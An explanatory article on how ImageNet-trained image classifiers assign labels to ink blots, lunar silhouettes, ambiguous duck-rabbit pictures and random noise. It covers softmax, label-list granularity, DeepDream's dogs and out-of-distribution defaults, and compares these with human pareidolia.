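# How ImageNet classifiers label abstract and ambiguous images

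## How an ImageNet classifier chooses a label, and what pareidolia is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category. Many of the best-studied classifiers learned their categories from ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and they can return only the names of those classes. This restriction rarely matters for an ordinary photograph of a teapot, but a classifier given a stain, a cloud or television static must still return "teapot" or one of the other 999 names. People who look at stains and clouds also report animals and faces that are not there, a tendency called pareidolia. Comparing pareidolia with a classifier's labeling is harder than it looks.

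Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who led a data visualization group at Google, gave four commercial vision systems six computer-made imitations of Rorschach ink blots, in which one half mirrors the other. According to Tech.co's *Can a Robot Really Have a Personality?*, one system labeled the six blots, in order, "hook, claw", "jigsaw puzzle", "mask", "hook, claw", "mask" and "pitcher, ewer". A class list in *Using Filter Banks in Convolutional Neural Networks for Texture Classification* (2016) confirms that "hook, claw" is the name of a single ImageNet class, so the system had given one answer, worded like a dictionary entry, though the experimenters joked that the double answers betrayed insecurity.

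That system came from a startup called MetaMind, and the wording suggests that its answers came from the ImageNet list or something close to it. Splinter's *This is how 4 different computers responded to the inkblot test* reports that it labeled a photograph of a palm tree as a bee or a quill pen, and that typing in the correction showed it had no label "palm tree". Another of the four systems, CloudSight, wrote short descriptions, and it described the first blot as "Rorschach image", which is unlike any ImageNet class name.

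### The photographs and their labels

ImageNet began in 2009 as a large image collection organised by WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms. ImageNet-1k is a much smaller subset of 1,000 classes, prepared for an annual recognition contest and released in its familiar form in 2012. "A model trained on ImageNet" usually means one trained on this subset, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, reports 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 for each class, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The classes cover animals, plants, foods, tools and a few kinds of place.

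ImageNet's builders started with the labels and then looked for pictures to match. They entered each class's WordNet synonyms into Flickr and other search engines, collected the results, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrow check in which workers saw a definition and a Wikipedia link, then confirmed or denied that the object was in the picture, without being offered a better-fitting label. One odd result is that every validation picture in the class "canoe" shows a kayak, which has no class of its own in ImageNet-1k.

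In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined the whole validation set with trained annotators. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that a third of the pictures deserved more than one label. Another 3.8% (1,886 pictures) contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes but are still labeled with one, so the forced choice is already present in the data. The study does not cover the training set, but that set also gives every picture exactly one label from the list, with no option for "none of these."

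A classifier with no "none of these" answer is called a *closed-set* classifier. Some ImageNet classifiers do have such an answer. For example, the version of Google's Inception network in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) has a 1,001st output for "none of the above".

### From pixels to a label

A typical program first shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, crops the central 224 × 224 square, and rescales the three colour channels. That leaves 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which the network passes through a stack of layers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into textures, parts and arrangements of parts. The stack outputs a much shorter list of numbers, the *features*, written here as $h$. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 of them.

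The network learns these features from labelled photographs rather than having them written by hand. Training adjusts its internal weights so that the right class scores higher. Google Research's *Inceptionism* gives the example of a fork, where the network should ideally learn that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines, and that size and colour do not matter. Training does not guarantee this, because it rewards the right label regardless of what in the photograph led to it.

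The last layer turns the features into one raw score for each class. This score is the *logit*. For class $k$ it is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. A formula called *softmax* then converts the 1,000 logits into 1,000 positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program reports the class with the largest $p_k$, which is always the class with the largest logit. Some class always has the largest logit, so the program reports a label for every image.

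Take a toy classifier with only three classes. The logits in this table are invented, and the probabilities follow from the formula.

| Picture | Logits: mask, hook, jigsaw puzzle | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| An ink blot | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| The same blot, with 10 taken off every logit | −8, −9, −10 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| A photograph of a mask lying on a jigsaw puzzle | 12, 3, 11.9 | 52.5%, under 0.1%, 47.5% |
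| Another ink blot | −1, −6, −7 | 99.1%, 0.7%, 0.2% |

For the first blot, $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$ are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The label with the largest logit therefore has probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. Subtracting 10 from every logit multiplies each term and the sum by $e^{-10}$, which cancels when we divide. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and the ratio of two probabilities, $p_i/p_j$, equals $e^{z_i - z_j}$.

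The last two rows show that a high probability means a label scored well above the other labels. In the photograph, "mask" has a logit of 12 but gets barely half the probability, because the puzzle is also in view and scores nearly as high. In the last blot, "mask" has a logit of −1 but gets 99.1%, because the other two classes score even lower. If a higher logit meant a closer match, the classifier would be giving the worse match a much higher probability. But the usual training objective depends only on the softmax probabilities, so nothing in it ties the overall level of the logits to how well a label fits.

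With 1,000 classes, the top class needs a larger lead to reach a given probability. If the other 999 classes tie, its score must be 6.9 higher than theirs for a probability of 50% and 11.5 higher for 99%, but any lead is enough to make it the label.

Real networks show the same spread in how far the top label leads. Shoji (2023), in *Classification of the lunar surface pattern by AI architectures*, reduced a NASA photograph of the Moon to a silhouette, with the dark lunar plains in black on a white background, and gave it to seven networks that use the 1,000 ImageNet labels. For one blurred version, ConvNeXt Large returned "nematode", a roundworm, at 60.7%, ahead of "Petri dish" at 3.0%, a logit lead of about 3. For the same silhouette, ResNet-50 returned "pick" at 4.7%, ahead of "nematode" at 4.2%, a lead of about 0.1. A table that listed only top labels would hide this difference.

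Shoji also showed that the top label depends on which other labels are available. One of his seven networks, CLIP, compares a picture with whatever phrases the user supplies, so the list of labels can change while the network and the picture stay the same. Given only the labels "rabbit" and "face", CLIP gave the higher probability to "rabbit" for a sharp-edged silhouette rotated to match the Moon's appearance from the equator. Given the 1,000 ImageNet names, it gave the three rabbit classes a combined 0.7%, and "oil filter" came first at 4.4%.

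### Pareidolia in people

Pareidolia means seeing a familiar object, often a face or an animal, in a pattern that does not depict one. The psychiatrist Karl Ludwig Kahlbaum introduced the word in German in 1866. *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026), a paper about animals in clouds, similarly defines it as the perception of meaningful patterns in ambiguous stimuli, using "ambiguous" loosely to mean "unclear". *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) classes it as a visual form of apophenia, the perception of patterns in random data. Researchers now know that pareidolia is common in healthy adults and in infants, though early writers took it for a symptom of psychosis. Rhesus macaques also look longer at objects with illusory faces than at similar objects without them.

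Pareidolia is selective, and most stains do not look like anything else. To explain why people do not see faces in every textured surface, Hamilton and colleagues propose a model which predicts that illusory faces are most frequent at a middling level of visual complexity, and their experiments with human subjects support this prediction. When somebody reports a camel in a cloud, the report carries information because the same person could have reported nothing. A closed-set classifier lacks that option because its task requires it to choose a label. Machine vision systems built for other tasks can have it. The face detector that Hamilton and colleagues tested, which was trained on human faces, could return no detection, and it detected few of the illusory faces in their collection.

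Other people's descriptions can also influence what someone sees in an image. Shoji remarks that once somebody says the Moon looks like a rabbit, others may begin to see the rabbit too.

### Four kinds of picture

Experiments in this area use pictures that differ in how much visual structure they contain. *Random noise* has the least. Software chooses the value of each pixel randomly and independently, so any apparent object is there by chance. *Shapeless or symmetric blots*, such as ink blots and the lunar silhouettes, have an outline, an area and often a mirror axis, but nobody made them to depict anything.

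*Indeterminate images* seem to show objects, with plausible surfaces, limbs and shadows, but the viewer cannot tell what the objects are. Some paintings and many pictures from early image generators are like this. *Ambiguous images* can be seen in two or more definite ways. The standard example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing that the psychologist Joseph Jastrow discussed in 1899.

Researchers use the terms "ambiguous" and "indeterminate" differently. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, call the duck-rabbit a form of indeterminate imagery. The distinction matters for scoring, because "duck" and "rabbit" are both correct answers to the duck-rabbit, while an indeterminate image has no set of correct answers.

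Hu and colleagues generated 300 pictures at five steps between duck and rabbit and made people choose one of the two words for each picture. For eight ImageNet classifiers, they compared the total softmax probability of the duck classes with that of the rabbit classes and ignored all other classes. People and classifiers thus faced the same forced choice, and the classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier along the scale than people did. This comparison is fair for a picture that really contains both a duck and a rabbit. For noise, the same procedure would still produce one of the two labels, but that label would mean very little.

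### When a label is pareidolia-like

A classifier might label an ink blot "mask" because the blot has two dark hollows at eye height and the network has learned that masks have them. It might also do so when nothing in the blot closely resembles any class, if "mask" has the highest of many low scores. The label is the same in both cases and, as the worked example showed, the probability can be too.

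Experiments can. A label deserves the name *pareidolia-like* if it meets three conditions:

1. The label follows structure in the image. An experimenter can point to a shape or arrangement, keep it, vary the rest (position, background, colour), and the label stays.
2. The label changes when that structure changes. Scrambling the arrangement, or filling in the two hollows, removes it.
3. The label recurs across networks, preferably ones with different designs and different training data.

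A label that fails the first two conditions results from forced choice, however high its probability. The third condition is the weakest on its own, because networks trained on the same photographs can share a bias unrelated to the picture being classified. The term "pareidolia" describes a relation between picture and label and does not imply anything about what a network experiences.

ImageNet classifiers clearly fail on random noise. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) gave each of four networks 1,000 noise images. VGG16 labeled 98.9% of them "doormat", although each new image rearranged every pixel, so the label did not depend on the arrangement. BN-Inception instead labeled 99.3% of them "chain mail", and DenseNet121 labeled 93.6% "prayer rug".

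A label can also recur without a planned test. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* describes how Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI firm Vicarious, pointed a phone app at a pattern of wavy lines that another group's network had labelled a starfish. The app used an unrelated network and its photo differed from the original image, but it also returned "starfish". This meets the third condition and partly meets the first. Nobody in the story altered the lines to check whether the label would disappear.

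The Moon is a harder and more typical case. When Shoji used the whole lunar disc, its round edge dominated and the networks tended to return round objects. When he removed the edge, the labels changed, which is an example of the second condition. For the silhouettes that remained, six of the seven networks, all but CLIP, had "nematode" in their top ten in each of the three blurred versions. The label also persisted when Shoji rotated the picture from the equatorial view to the view from 25 degrees north. But only two networks had it in their top ten for the unblurred version, and ConvNeXt Large switched from "fig" to "nematode" when Shoji applied a light blur that kept the overall shape. The label recurs and responds to the image, but it seems to depend partly on the softness of the edges, whereas a person would look at the shape.

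The rabbit does worse. In every network except CLIP, the three rabbit classes together got at most 0.3% of the probability, which is what they would get if all thousand classes were equally likely. Shoji counts one of these results, from ConvNeXt Large, as a sign of some resemblance because it matched that network's tenth-ranked label, but a result no higher than an even share is not evidence of resemblance. CLIP's highest figure, about 2%, is nearly seven times an even share and so harder to dismiss. To attribute it to the rabbit's outline, one would want a control silhouette with the same amount of black in scattered patches, and Shoji's four images do not include one.

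## What "label prior" can mean for a classifier trained on ImageNet

If a classifier spread its probability evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet labels, rabbits would get 0.3% and dogs 11.8%, simply because the list has three names for rabbits and 118 for dogs. An even guess over labels therefore already looks like a preference for dogs. One could call this a *label prior*, meaning something that makes some labels likelier than others before the picture gives any evidence. But the phrase can refer to at least four different things, and an odd label that one of them explains may have nothing to do with the other three:

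- *Class frequency* is the number of training photographs that carry a label.
- *Granularity* is the number of labels the list has for one kind of thing.
- A *learned default* is a label that a particular network leans towards when the picture gives it little to go on.
- *Framing* is the way photographers usually compose pictures of a class, for example how much of the frame the object fills.

Bayes' rule shows how they relate. A classifier that had learned its task perfectly would have these logits:

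$$z_k = \ln P(x \mid k) + \ln \pi_k + c$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the class frequency, meaning the share of training photographs in class $k$, $P(x \mid k)$ is how probable the picture $x$ is among photographs of that class, and $c$ is the same for every class. Granularity matters when we add classes together, since the share of dogs is the sum of 118 values of $\pi_k$. Framing is part of $P(x \mid k)$, so it is not strictly a prior, though it can favour a label before any detail of the object does. The formula does not cover the learned default, because training pushes a network towards these logits only on pictures like the training photographs.

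### Class frequency

Class frequency is the easiest of the four to test, and in ImageNet-1k it explains very little. The smallest class has 732 photographs (0.057% of the total) and the largest has 1,300 (0.101%), so their values of $\ln \pi_k$ differ by $\ln(1300/732)$, or 0.57. A label needs a lead of 6.9 over tied rivals to reach 50%, so a difference of 0.57 can break a near-tie but cannot produce a confident answer.

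Most classes are also much closer in size than that. The training set has only 18,833 fewer photographs than it would if all 1,000 classes had the maximum of 1,300, so at most 62 classes can have fewer than 1,000. Class sizes varied more in the first contest, in 2010. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, they ranged from 668 to 3,047 photographs, which allows a logit difference of about 1.5.

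### How finely the list divides things

The ImageNet class list has 118 labels for domestic dogs. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* numbers the classes from 0 in the order of their WordNet identifiers, which keeps related animals together, and domestic dogs run without a gap from 151 (Chihuahua) to 268 (Mexican hairless). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* also gives 118, leaving out wolves, foxes and wild dogs, but a caption in the organisers' account gives 120 breeds. Adding the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog brings the count to 121, so including them doesn't explain the caption's figure. That figure may come from a separate trial task in the 2012 contest, which had 120 dog breeds.

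Labels 0 to 397 are animals, and label 398 is "abacus". *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a study of ImageNet's wildlife photographs, also counts 398 animal labels: 269 living wild animals, 127 domestic breeds and two extinct animals, the trilobite and the triceratops. Animals thus make up 39.8% of the labels, and dogs make up 29.6% of the animal labels.

The list leans towards dogs because of a choice the contest's organisers made. In 2010 they drew classes at random from the larger ImageNet and removed obscure ones by hand. The following year they changed 321 classes, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that have no clear outline to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) points out that earlier collections for that purpose had used birds or styles of clothing, and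 offers no particular reason for the choice of dogs.

The table shows what an even guess over labels does to five familiar animals. The last column leaves out every other label.

| Kind of animal | Labels | Share of all 1,000 labels | Share among these five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 118 | 11.8% | 91.5% |
| Domestic cat | 5 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Rabbit or hare | 3 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Duck | 2 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
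| Horse | 1 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

An even guess over the five kinds of animal would give each 20%. The only horse label is "sorrel", a reddish-brown colour of horse. Together, 118 labels with equal logits have the same probability as one label whose logit is about 4.8 higher, since $\ln 118$ is 4.77. This difference is more than eight times the largest advantage that class frequency can give.

Granularity also affects how many photographs of each kind of thing the network learns from, because ImageNet-1k's classes are nearly equal in size. The 118 dog classes contain between 86,000 and 153,000 training photographs in total, while the three rabbit classes contain at most 3,900.

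Having many dog labels need not make a dog the top label more often, because a program normally reports the single most probable label, not a sum over related labels. Suppose a network shown a vague furry shape gives 80% of its probability to dogs, spread evenly over the breeds, 2% to "teapot", and less to any other label. Each breed then gets less than 0.7%, so the program reports "teapot". Real networks do not spread probability so evenly within a category, but the example shows that splitting a category into many labels can make it appear less often in a table of top labels while increasing its share in a table of summed probabilities.

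It is also unclear what counts as one "kind of thing", because some ImageNet labels overlap. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts the labels into groups, including 20 primates, three birds of prey and three elephants. One elephant label is "tusker", and Kisel and colleagues object that Indian and African elephants are tuskers too. They also note that a "bathtub" is a "tub" and that a "space bar" is part of a "computer keyboard". The organisers' rule against overlap only forbade one class from being an ancestor of another in WordNet's hierarchy, so it allowed these pairs.

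### Why DeepDream pictures fill with dogs

DeepDream is the best-known case in which people blame the label list for what a network "sees". Three Google engineers, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka, described the technique in June 2015, and Google released code for it the next month. It alters a picture so as to strengthen whatever a chosen layer of the network already responds to:

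1. The user picks a starting picture and a layer.
2. The program runs the picture through the network as far as that layer and records how strongly each unit responds. Call these responses $a_i$.
3. It works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the responses, and changes the pixels so that the responses grow.
4. It puts the altered picture through the network and repeats the process, sometimes zooming in a little each time.

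A simple quantity to increase in the third step is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the response of unit $i$. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is $\sum_i a_i \nabla a_i$, so each unit's gradient is weighted by its response. This produces a feedback loop. In Google Research's example, a cloud that looks slightly like a bird comes to look more like one, which makes the bird units respond more strongly on the next pass, until a detailed bird appears.

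When the chosen layer is in the middle of the network, this loop doesn't use the 1,000 labels. It computes no logits or softmax, so the dogs can't result from a forced choice among labels. If the label list is responsible for them, it must have influenced the features earlier, during training.

This could plausibly happen through the features the network learns. Telling a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier requires close attention to muzzles, ears and coats, and training on about 12% of the photographs encourages features that help with such distinctions. Researchers found such features in Inception, the network that won the 2014 contest and gave DeepDream its original name, "Inceptionism". *Feature Visualization* reports units in one middle layer that respond to dogs on leashes, and units in the next layer that respond to dog snouts. *Zoom In* describes how the network assembles a dog's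 head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. If a patch of carpet or cloud weakly activates a snout unit, DeepDream can amplify that response.

Google's post supports the general point that training data matter. When Google's engineers started from random noise and used a network that MIT had trained on photographs of places, the resulting pictures were full of buildings and landscapes. The post also explains the animals in an altered photograph of clouds by saying the network "was trained mostly on images of animals". If that network was trained on ImageNet-1k, "mostly" is too strong, because only about 40% of the photographs in that dataset show animals.

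The number of dog labels does not explain everything. The layers with dog units also have units for wheels, houses, primates, snake heads and restaurant dishes. In *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), enhancing an earlier layer produced chalice-like bowls instead of the famous "puppy slugs". The starting picture also matters. Google's engineers found that horizons tended to turn into towers and pagodas, and leaves into birds and insects. Their post shows selected pictures and does not count how often dogs appear. Of the four hybrid creatures it names ("Admiral Dog!", "The Pig-Snail", "The Camel-Bird" and "The Dog-Fish"), two are part dog. People may also have shared the dog pictures more than the others.

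The comparison with the places network is also limited because that network had both different photographs and different labels, so their effects can't be separated. A better test would merge the 118 breeds into a single label, "dog", keep every photograph, and train the network again. If the dogs faded from the pictures, the fine division of labels would be the cause, whereas if they stayed, the number of dog photographs would be the better explanation. Google's post reports no such test, so the 118 labels are a good reason to expect dog features in the network, but a much weaker reason to expect dogs in any given picture.

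### Two duck labels and three rabbit labels

The duck-rabbit experiment by Hu and colleagues lets us check label counts against measured answers. They made their pictures with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. It first converts a phrase into a long list of numbers, and the researchers mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit in steps of 10 percentage points. For each mixture, they made ten pictures at each of six guidance scales, which set how strongly the text steers the image, for a total of 300.

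Twenty people took part, and the researchers excluded one for unrealistic responses. The other 19 viewed all 300 pictures on their own devices, in random order and for half a second each, and chose "duck" or "rabbit" for each one. For each person and guidance scale, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "rabbit" answers. The *boundary* is the mixture at which the curve reaches one half. A boundary below 0.5 means that "rabbit" becomes the more likely answer before the mixture is half rabbit.

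The eight classifiers included ResNet-50, the older AlexNet, and CORnet-S, whose design borrows from biological vision. To simulate 19 participants per classifier, the researchers randomly drew "rabbit" or "duck" 19 times for each picture, weighted by the classifier's relative probabilities for the two labels.

| Guidance scale | Boundary in people | Boundary in the eight classifiers |
|---|---|---|
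| 2.5 | 0.494 | 0.362 to 0.427 |
| 5.0 | 0.478 | 0.389 to 0.431 |
| 7.5 | 0.480 | 0.399 to 0.455 |
| 10.0 | 0.469 | 0.410 to 0.441 |
| 12.5 | 0.489 | 0.426 to 0.455 |
| 15.0 | 0.485 | 0.430 to 0.464 |

The boundary leans towards rabbit by about 0.01 to 0.03 in people and 0.04 to 0.14 in classifiers. At two of the six scales, the 95% interval for people includes zero. Most classifiers also switched more sharply from one animal to the other than people did, but AlexNet switched much more gradually than people at the two highest scales.

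ImageNet has two duck labels ("drake" and "red-breasted merganser") and three rabbit labels ("wood rabbit", "hare" and "Angora"), so the extra rabbit label is an obvious suspect. Whether it can tilt the result depends on how one combines the labels. Hu and colleagues averaged the probabilities within each animal, and then divided the rabbit average by the sum of the two averages. Adding up the probabilities would have been the other natural choice. The two methods disagree even in very simple cases:

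| Probabilities from the classifier | "Rabbit" after summing | "Rabbit" after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels get the same probability | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Each animal gets the same total, split evenly among its labels | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the first case every label has probability $p$. Summing gives $3p/(3p+2p)$, or 0.6, so the third rabbit label counts as extra evidence for rabbits. Averaging gives $p/(p+p)$ and removes this advantage. In the second case each animal has a total of $q$. The rabbit average is $q/3$ and the duck average is $q/2$, so averaging gives

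$$\frac{q/3}{q/3 + q/2} = 0.4$$

and penalises the rabbits for having their probability split three ways.

Averaging therefore either cancels the effect of the third rabbit label or tilts the result towards duck, so it cannot have caused the lean towards rabbit that all eight classifiers showed. Each classifier's rabbit and duck averages were already equal for pictures from mixtures that were less than half rabbit. Summing the probabilities instead would have multiplied the odds of "rabbit" by 1.5 and made the lean slightly larger. Going by the slopes of the fitted curves, the boundaries would have moved by roughly another 0.01 to 0.03.

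A difference in what the labels cover could still play a part. The three rabbit labels together describe almost any rabbit, while the two duck labels cover only drakes (male ducks) and mergansers (diving ducks with thin bills). A classifier might assign some of the probability for a half-formed duck to "goose" or another bird, and the calculation ignores those labels. As a control, the researchers generated 120 pictures from the pure phrases. Seven classifiers sorted all of them correctly, and AlexNet missed one. The duck labels evidently work for clear ducks, which limits this explanation but doesn't exclude it, because the boundary depends on unclear ducks.

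The researchers repeated the experiment with images of elephants and rabbits and 20 new participants. Classifiers again tended to lean further towards rabbit than people did, but the shifts were smaller, and AlexNet leaned towards elephant at every guidance scale. The comparison included the Indian and African elephant labels but not "tusker", which should have put elephant at a disadvantage if missing labels mattered a great deal. The three rabbit labels were the same in both experiments, yet the lean towards rabbit was strong in the first and weak in the second, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for the word "rabbit".

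Hu and colleagues leave open whether the cause may lie in the classifiers' training or in the generated pictures. The slight lean in people's responses suggests that the pictures contribute, since an equal mixture of two lists of numbers need not look like an equal mixture of two animals. But people and classifiers labeled the same pictures, so the gap between them needs another explanation, such as a learned bias in the classifiers or a difference in which parts of the picture each uses.

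### How photographers frame each class

Photographers frame different subjects differently, and the organisers of the ImageNet contest measured some of these differences. The object covers 35.8% of the image in the average ImageNet class, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes. T-shirts, spiderwebs and manhole covers fill more than half of the image on average, while ping-pong balls are small and can appear anywhere in it.

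A second measure accounts for position. The box around the object in one photograph is copied onto another photograph of the same class and compared with the box around the object there. The two match if their overlap is at least half the total area they cover. In the average ImageNet class this happens 20.8% of the time, against 8.7% in PASCAL VOC. For basketballs, ping-pong balls, swimming trunks and rubber erasers it happens less than 0.2% of the time. When critics complained that ImageNet's objects were too large and too central, the organisers replied that the 537 classes with the smallest objects have the same average object size as PASCAL VOC, 24.1%. This is a fair defence of the benchmark's difficulty, and it also confirms that framing varies a great deal between classes.

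A classifier can use these habits because its training doesn't separate how an object looks from how people usually photograph it. A plain disc that fills the frame looks more like the usual photograph of a manhole cover than that of a ping-pong ball, although both objects are round. Tests with controlled shapes are needed to show whether a mass at the centre of an abstract picture works as such a cue.

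Photographs of an object also tend to include the same other things. Google's engineers used a network to generate pictures of dumbbells, starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the network's score for that class. The results had muscular arms attached, and the engineers suggested that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A long pale shape beside two dark lumps might therefore raise the score for "dumbbell" largely because the pale shape resembles an arm.

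### What a network falls back on

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give a general theory of the learned default in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They argue that as pictures become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to drift towards one constant answer. Such unfamiliar pictures are called *out-of-distribution inputs*. The constant answer is often close to what the paper calls the *optimal constant solution*, which is the best answer a network could give if it had to answer every training picture in the same way.

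For an ordinary classifier it is easy to work out. Training minimises the average of $-\ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the probabilities must be the same for every picture, this average is

$$L(p) = -\sum_k \pi_k \ln p_k$$

and it is smallest when $p_k = \pi_k$ for every class. A network that ignores the picture does best by repeating the class frequencies of the training set.

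In the proposed mechanism, a trained layer's weights respond strongly to a limited set of feature directions, the ones that training pictures use. An unfamiliar picture produces features that lie partly outside this set, so the next layer responds more weakly, and this weakening accumulates from layer to layer. By the last layer the features $h$ may be small. In the formula $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, the first term then shrinks and the constant $b_k$ dominates. Constants in earlier layers contribute in the same way.

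Kang and colleagues checked these steps by rotating handwritten digits and adding noise to small photographs. As the rotation or noise increased, the responses in later layers weakened. They also calculated what the networks would output if the features at a late layer were zero, and this output was close to the optimal constant solution. A mathematical analysis of simplified networks supports both parts of the mechanism, but the part about the constants requires the extra assumption that the training examples hardest for the network to separate have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

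Across eight datasets, outputs generally moved closer to the constant as the test images or texts became easier to tell apart from the training data. For ImageNet, the researchers trained ResNet-50 on 200 of the classes and tested it on sketches and artistic renditions. Those images still show objects from the class list, so applying the result to ink blots is an extrapolation.

ImageNet-1k's classes are nearly balanced, so the optimal constant solution is nearly flat, giving every label a probability between 0.057% and 0.101%. The theory then predicts that a network's output on unfamiliar images should become nearly uniform, without a preference for any particular object. Small differences in the constants, or whatever remains of the features, will still decide which label ranks first. A network could therefore return the same label for thousands of unfamiliar images and still fit the theory,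 as long as that label's probability is only slightly higher than the others.

ImageNet's balanced classes also make the theory harder to test. A classifier that falls back on the class frequencies it learned from a balanced dataset gives every label about the same probability, but so does any classifier whose logits shrink towards zero. Kang and colleagues distinguished the two explanations with a different kind of network, which predicts a value and its margin of error. The margin grew on unfamiliar inputs, which shrinking alone would not cause. Training a classifier on deliberately unequal classes would be another way to distinguish them.

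Some of the answers already described do not look like a drift to a flat constant. For the blurred Moon, ConvNeXt Large gave "nematode" about 600 times an even share of the probability, and even ResNet-50's low-confidence answer, "pick", got 47 times an even share. The networks' features still responded to something in those silhouettes. The default labels for random noise are also hard to explain this way, because they differ between networks ("doormat" for one, "chain mail" for another). The optimal constant solution depends only on the training labels, so networks trained on the same photographs should share it. The choice of label must then come from the individual network, which is consistent with the theory only if the top label's lead over the others is small.

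Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger responses than ordinary digits, and outputs further from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs weakened the responses, as the theory predicts, but adding random bright and dark pixels strengthened them and raised the estimated ages. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, a classifier with labels such as "doormat" and "chain mail" might likewise treat noise as evidence of a rough surface.

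## The labels classifiers give to random noise

Random noise is the extreme case of a picture without objects. ImageNet networks mostly give it the same few labels, whereas a classifier with no bias towards any label might spread its answers fairly evenly. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* used 1,000 images of Gaussian noise, whose pixel values followed a bell curve with the same mean and variance as ImageNet's photographs. The table gives the full answers of the four networks that classified them.

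| Network | Most common label | Other labels, with the number of images out of 1,000 | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | chain mail (99.3%) | prayer rug (3), doormat (2), chain (2) | 1.05 |
| VGG16 | doormat (98.9%) | sandbar (10), dishrag (1) | 1.07 |
| DenseNet121 | prayer rug (93.6%) | chain mail (60), nematode (4) | 1.29 |
| ResNet50 | window screen (78.8%) | jean (137), tennis ball (38), armadillo (28), golf ball (8), goose (1) | 2.08 |

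The last column condenses each row into a single figure. If $q_k$ is the share of pictures that got label $k$, the *effective number of labels* is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$N = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

A network that used $n$ labels equally often would have $N = n$, so one that always gave the same label would have $N = 1$. For BN-Inception, the four terms of the sum are 0.0070, 0.0174, 0.0124 and 0.0124, so $H$ is 0.049 and $N$ is 1.05, where the maximum possible is 1,000. ResNet50 returned six labels, but its answers are about as concentrated as if it had used two labels equally often.

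Together, the 4,000 answers contain 13 different labels, and the effective number of labels is 4.9. The labels therefore vary mostly between networks and very little between pictures.

These figures cover four network designs from 2014 to 2016, and nobody appears to have published the same tally for a newer network.

### Why different noise gets the same label

The 99.3% figure is a share of pictures, not a probability that the network assigned to a label. The two can differ widely because noise images differ in every pixel but have almost identical averages. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 values in each colour channel, so its average brightness varies only 1/224 as much as a single pixel does.

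Three of the four networks, all but VGG16, average their final features across the whole image before computing the logits. The features, and therefore the logits, should then be similar for every noise image, so testing a thousand such images is closer to repeating one test than to running a thousand separate ones. This similarity lets a label win almost every time with a small but steady lead. Suppose the logit for "chain mail" exceeds the runner-up's by 0.5 on average, and this lead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. "Chain mail" then beats the runner-up on 99.4% of images, even though a lead of 0.5 makes it only 1.6 times as probable.

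*Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports that Inception-v4, a later relative of BN-Inception, gave 100 noise images an average probability of 8.4% for "kite" (in ImageNet, the bird of prey) and 3.1% for "envelope". The top five labels together got 19.6%. These probabilities are far too low to show confidence, but 8.4% is still 84 times an even share, whereas the theory of drift towards a constant answer predicts nearly flat output. The tally for the four older networks counts only top labels, so their probabilities could have been this low or much higher.

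### A million patterns on seven networks

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) borrowed a method from research on human vision. An experimenter shows an observer many noise patterns and averages those that received the same answer. If the answers depend on chance structure in the noise, the average reveals the shape that prompted them.

The method worked on a small network trained to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Borji and Lin gave the network a million noise images and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits. Used as crude templates, the ten averages classified 25.8% of real test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The arrangement of the pixels therefore affected some of this network's answers to noise, which is the first condition for calling a label pareidolia-like.

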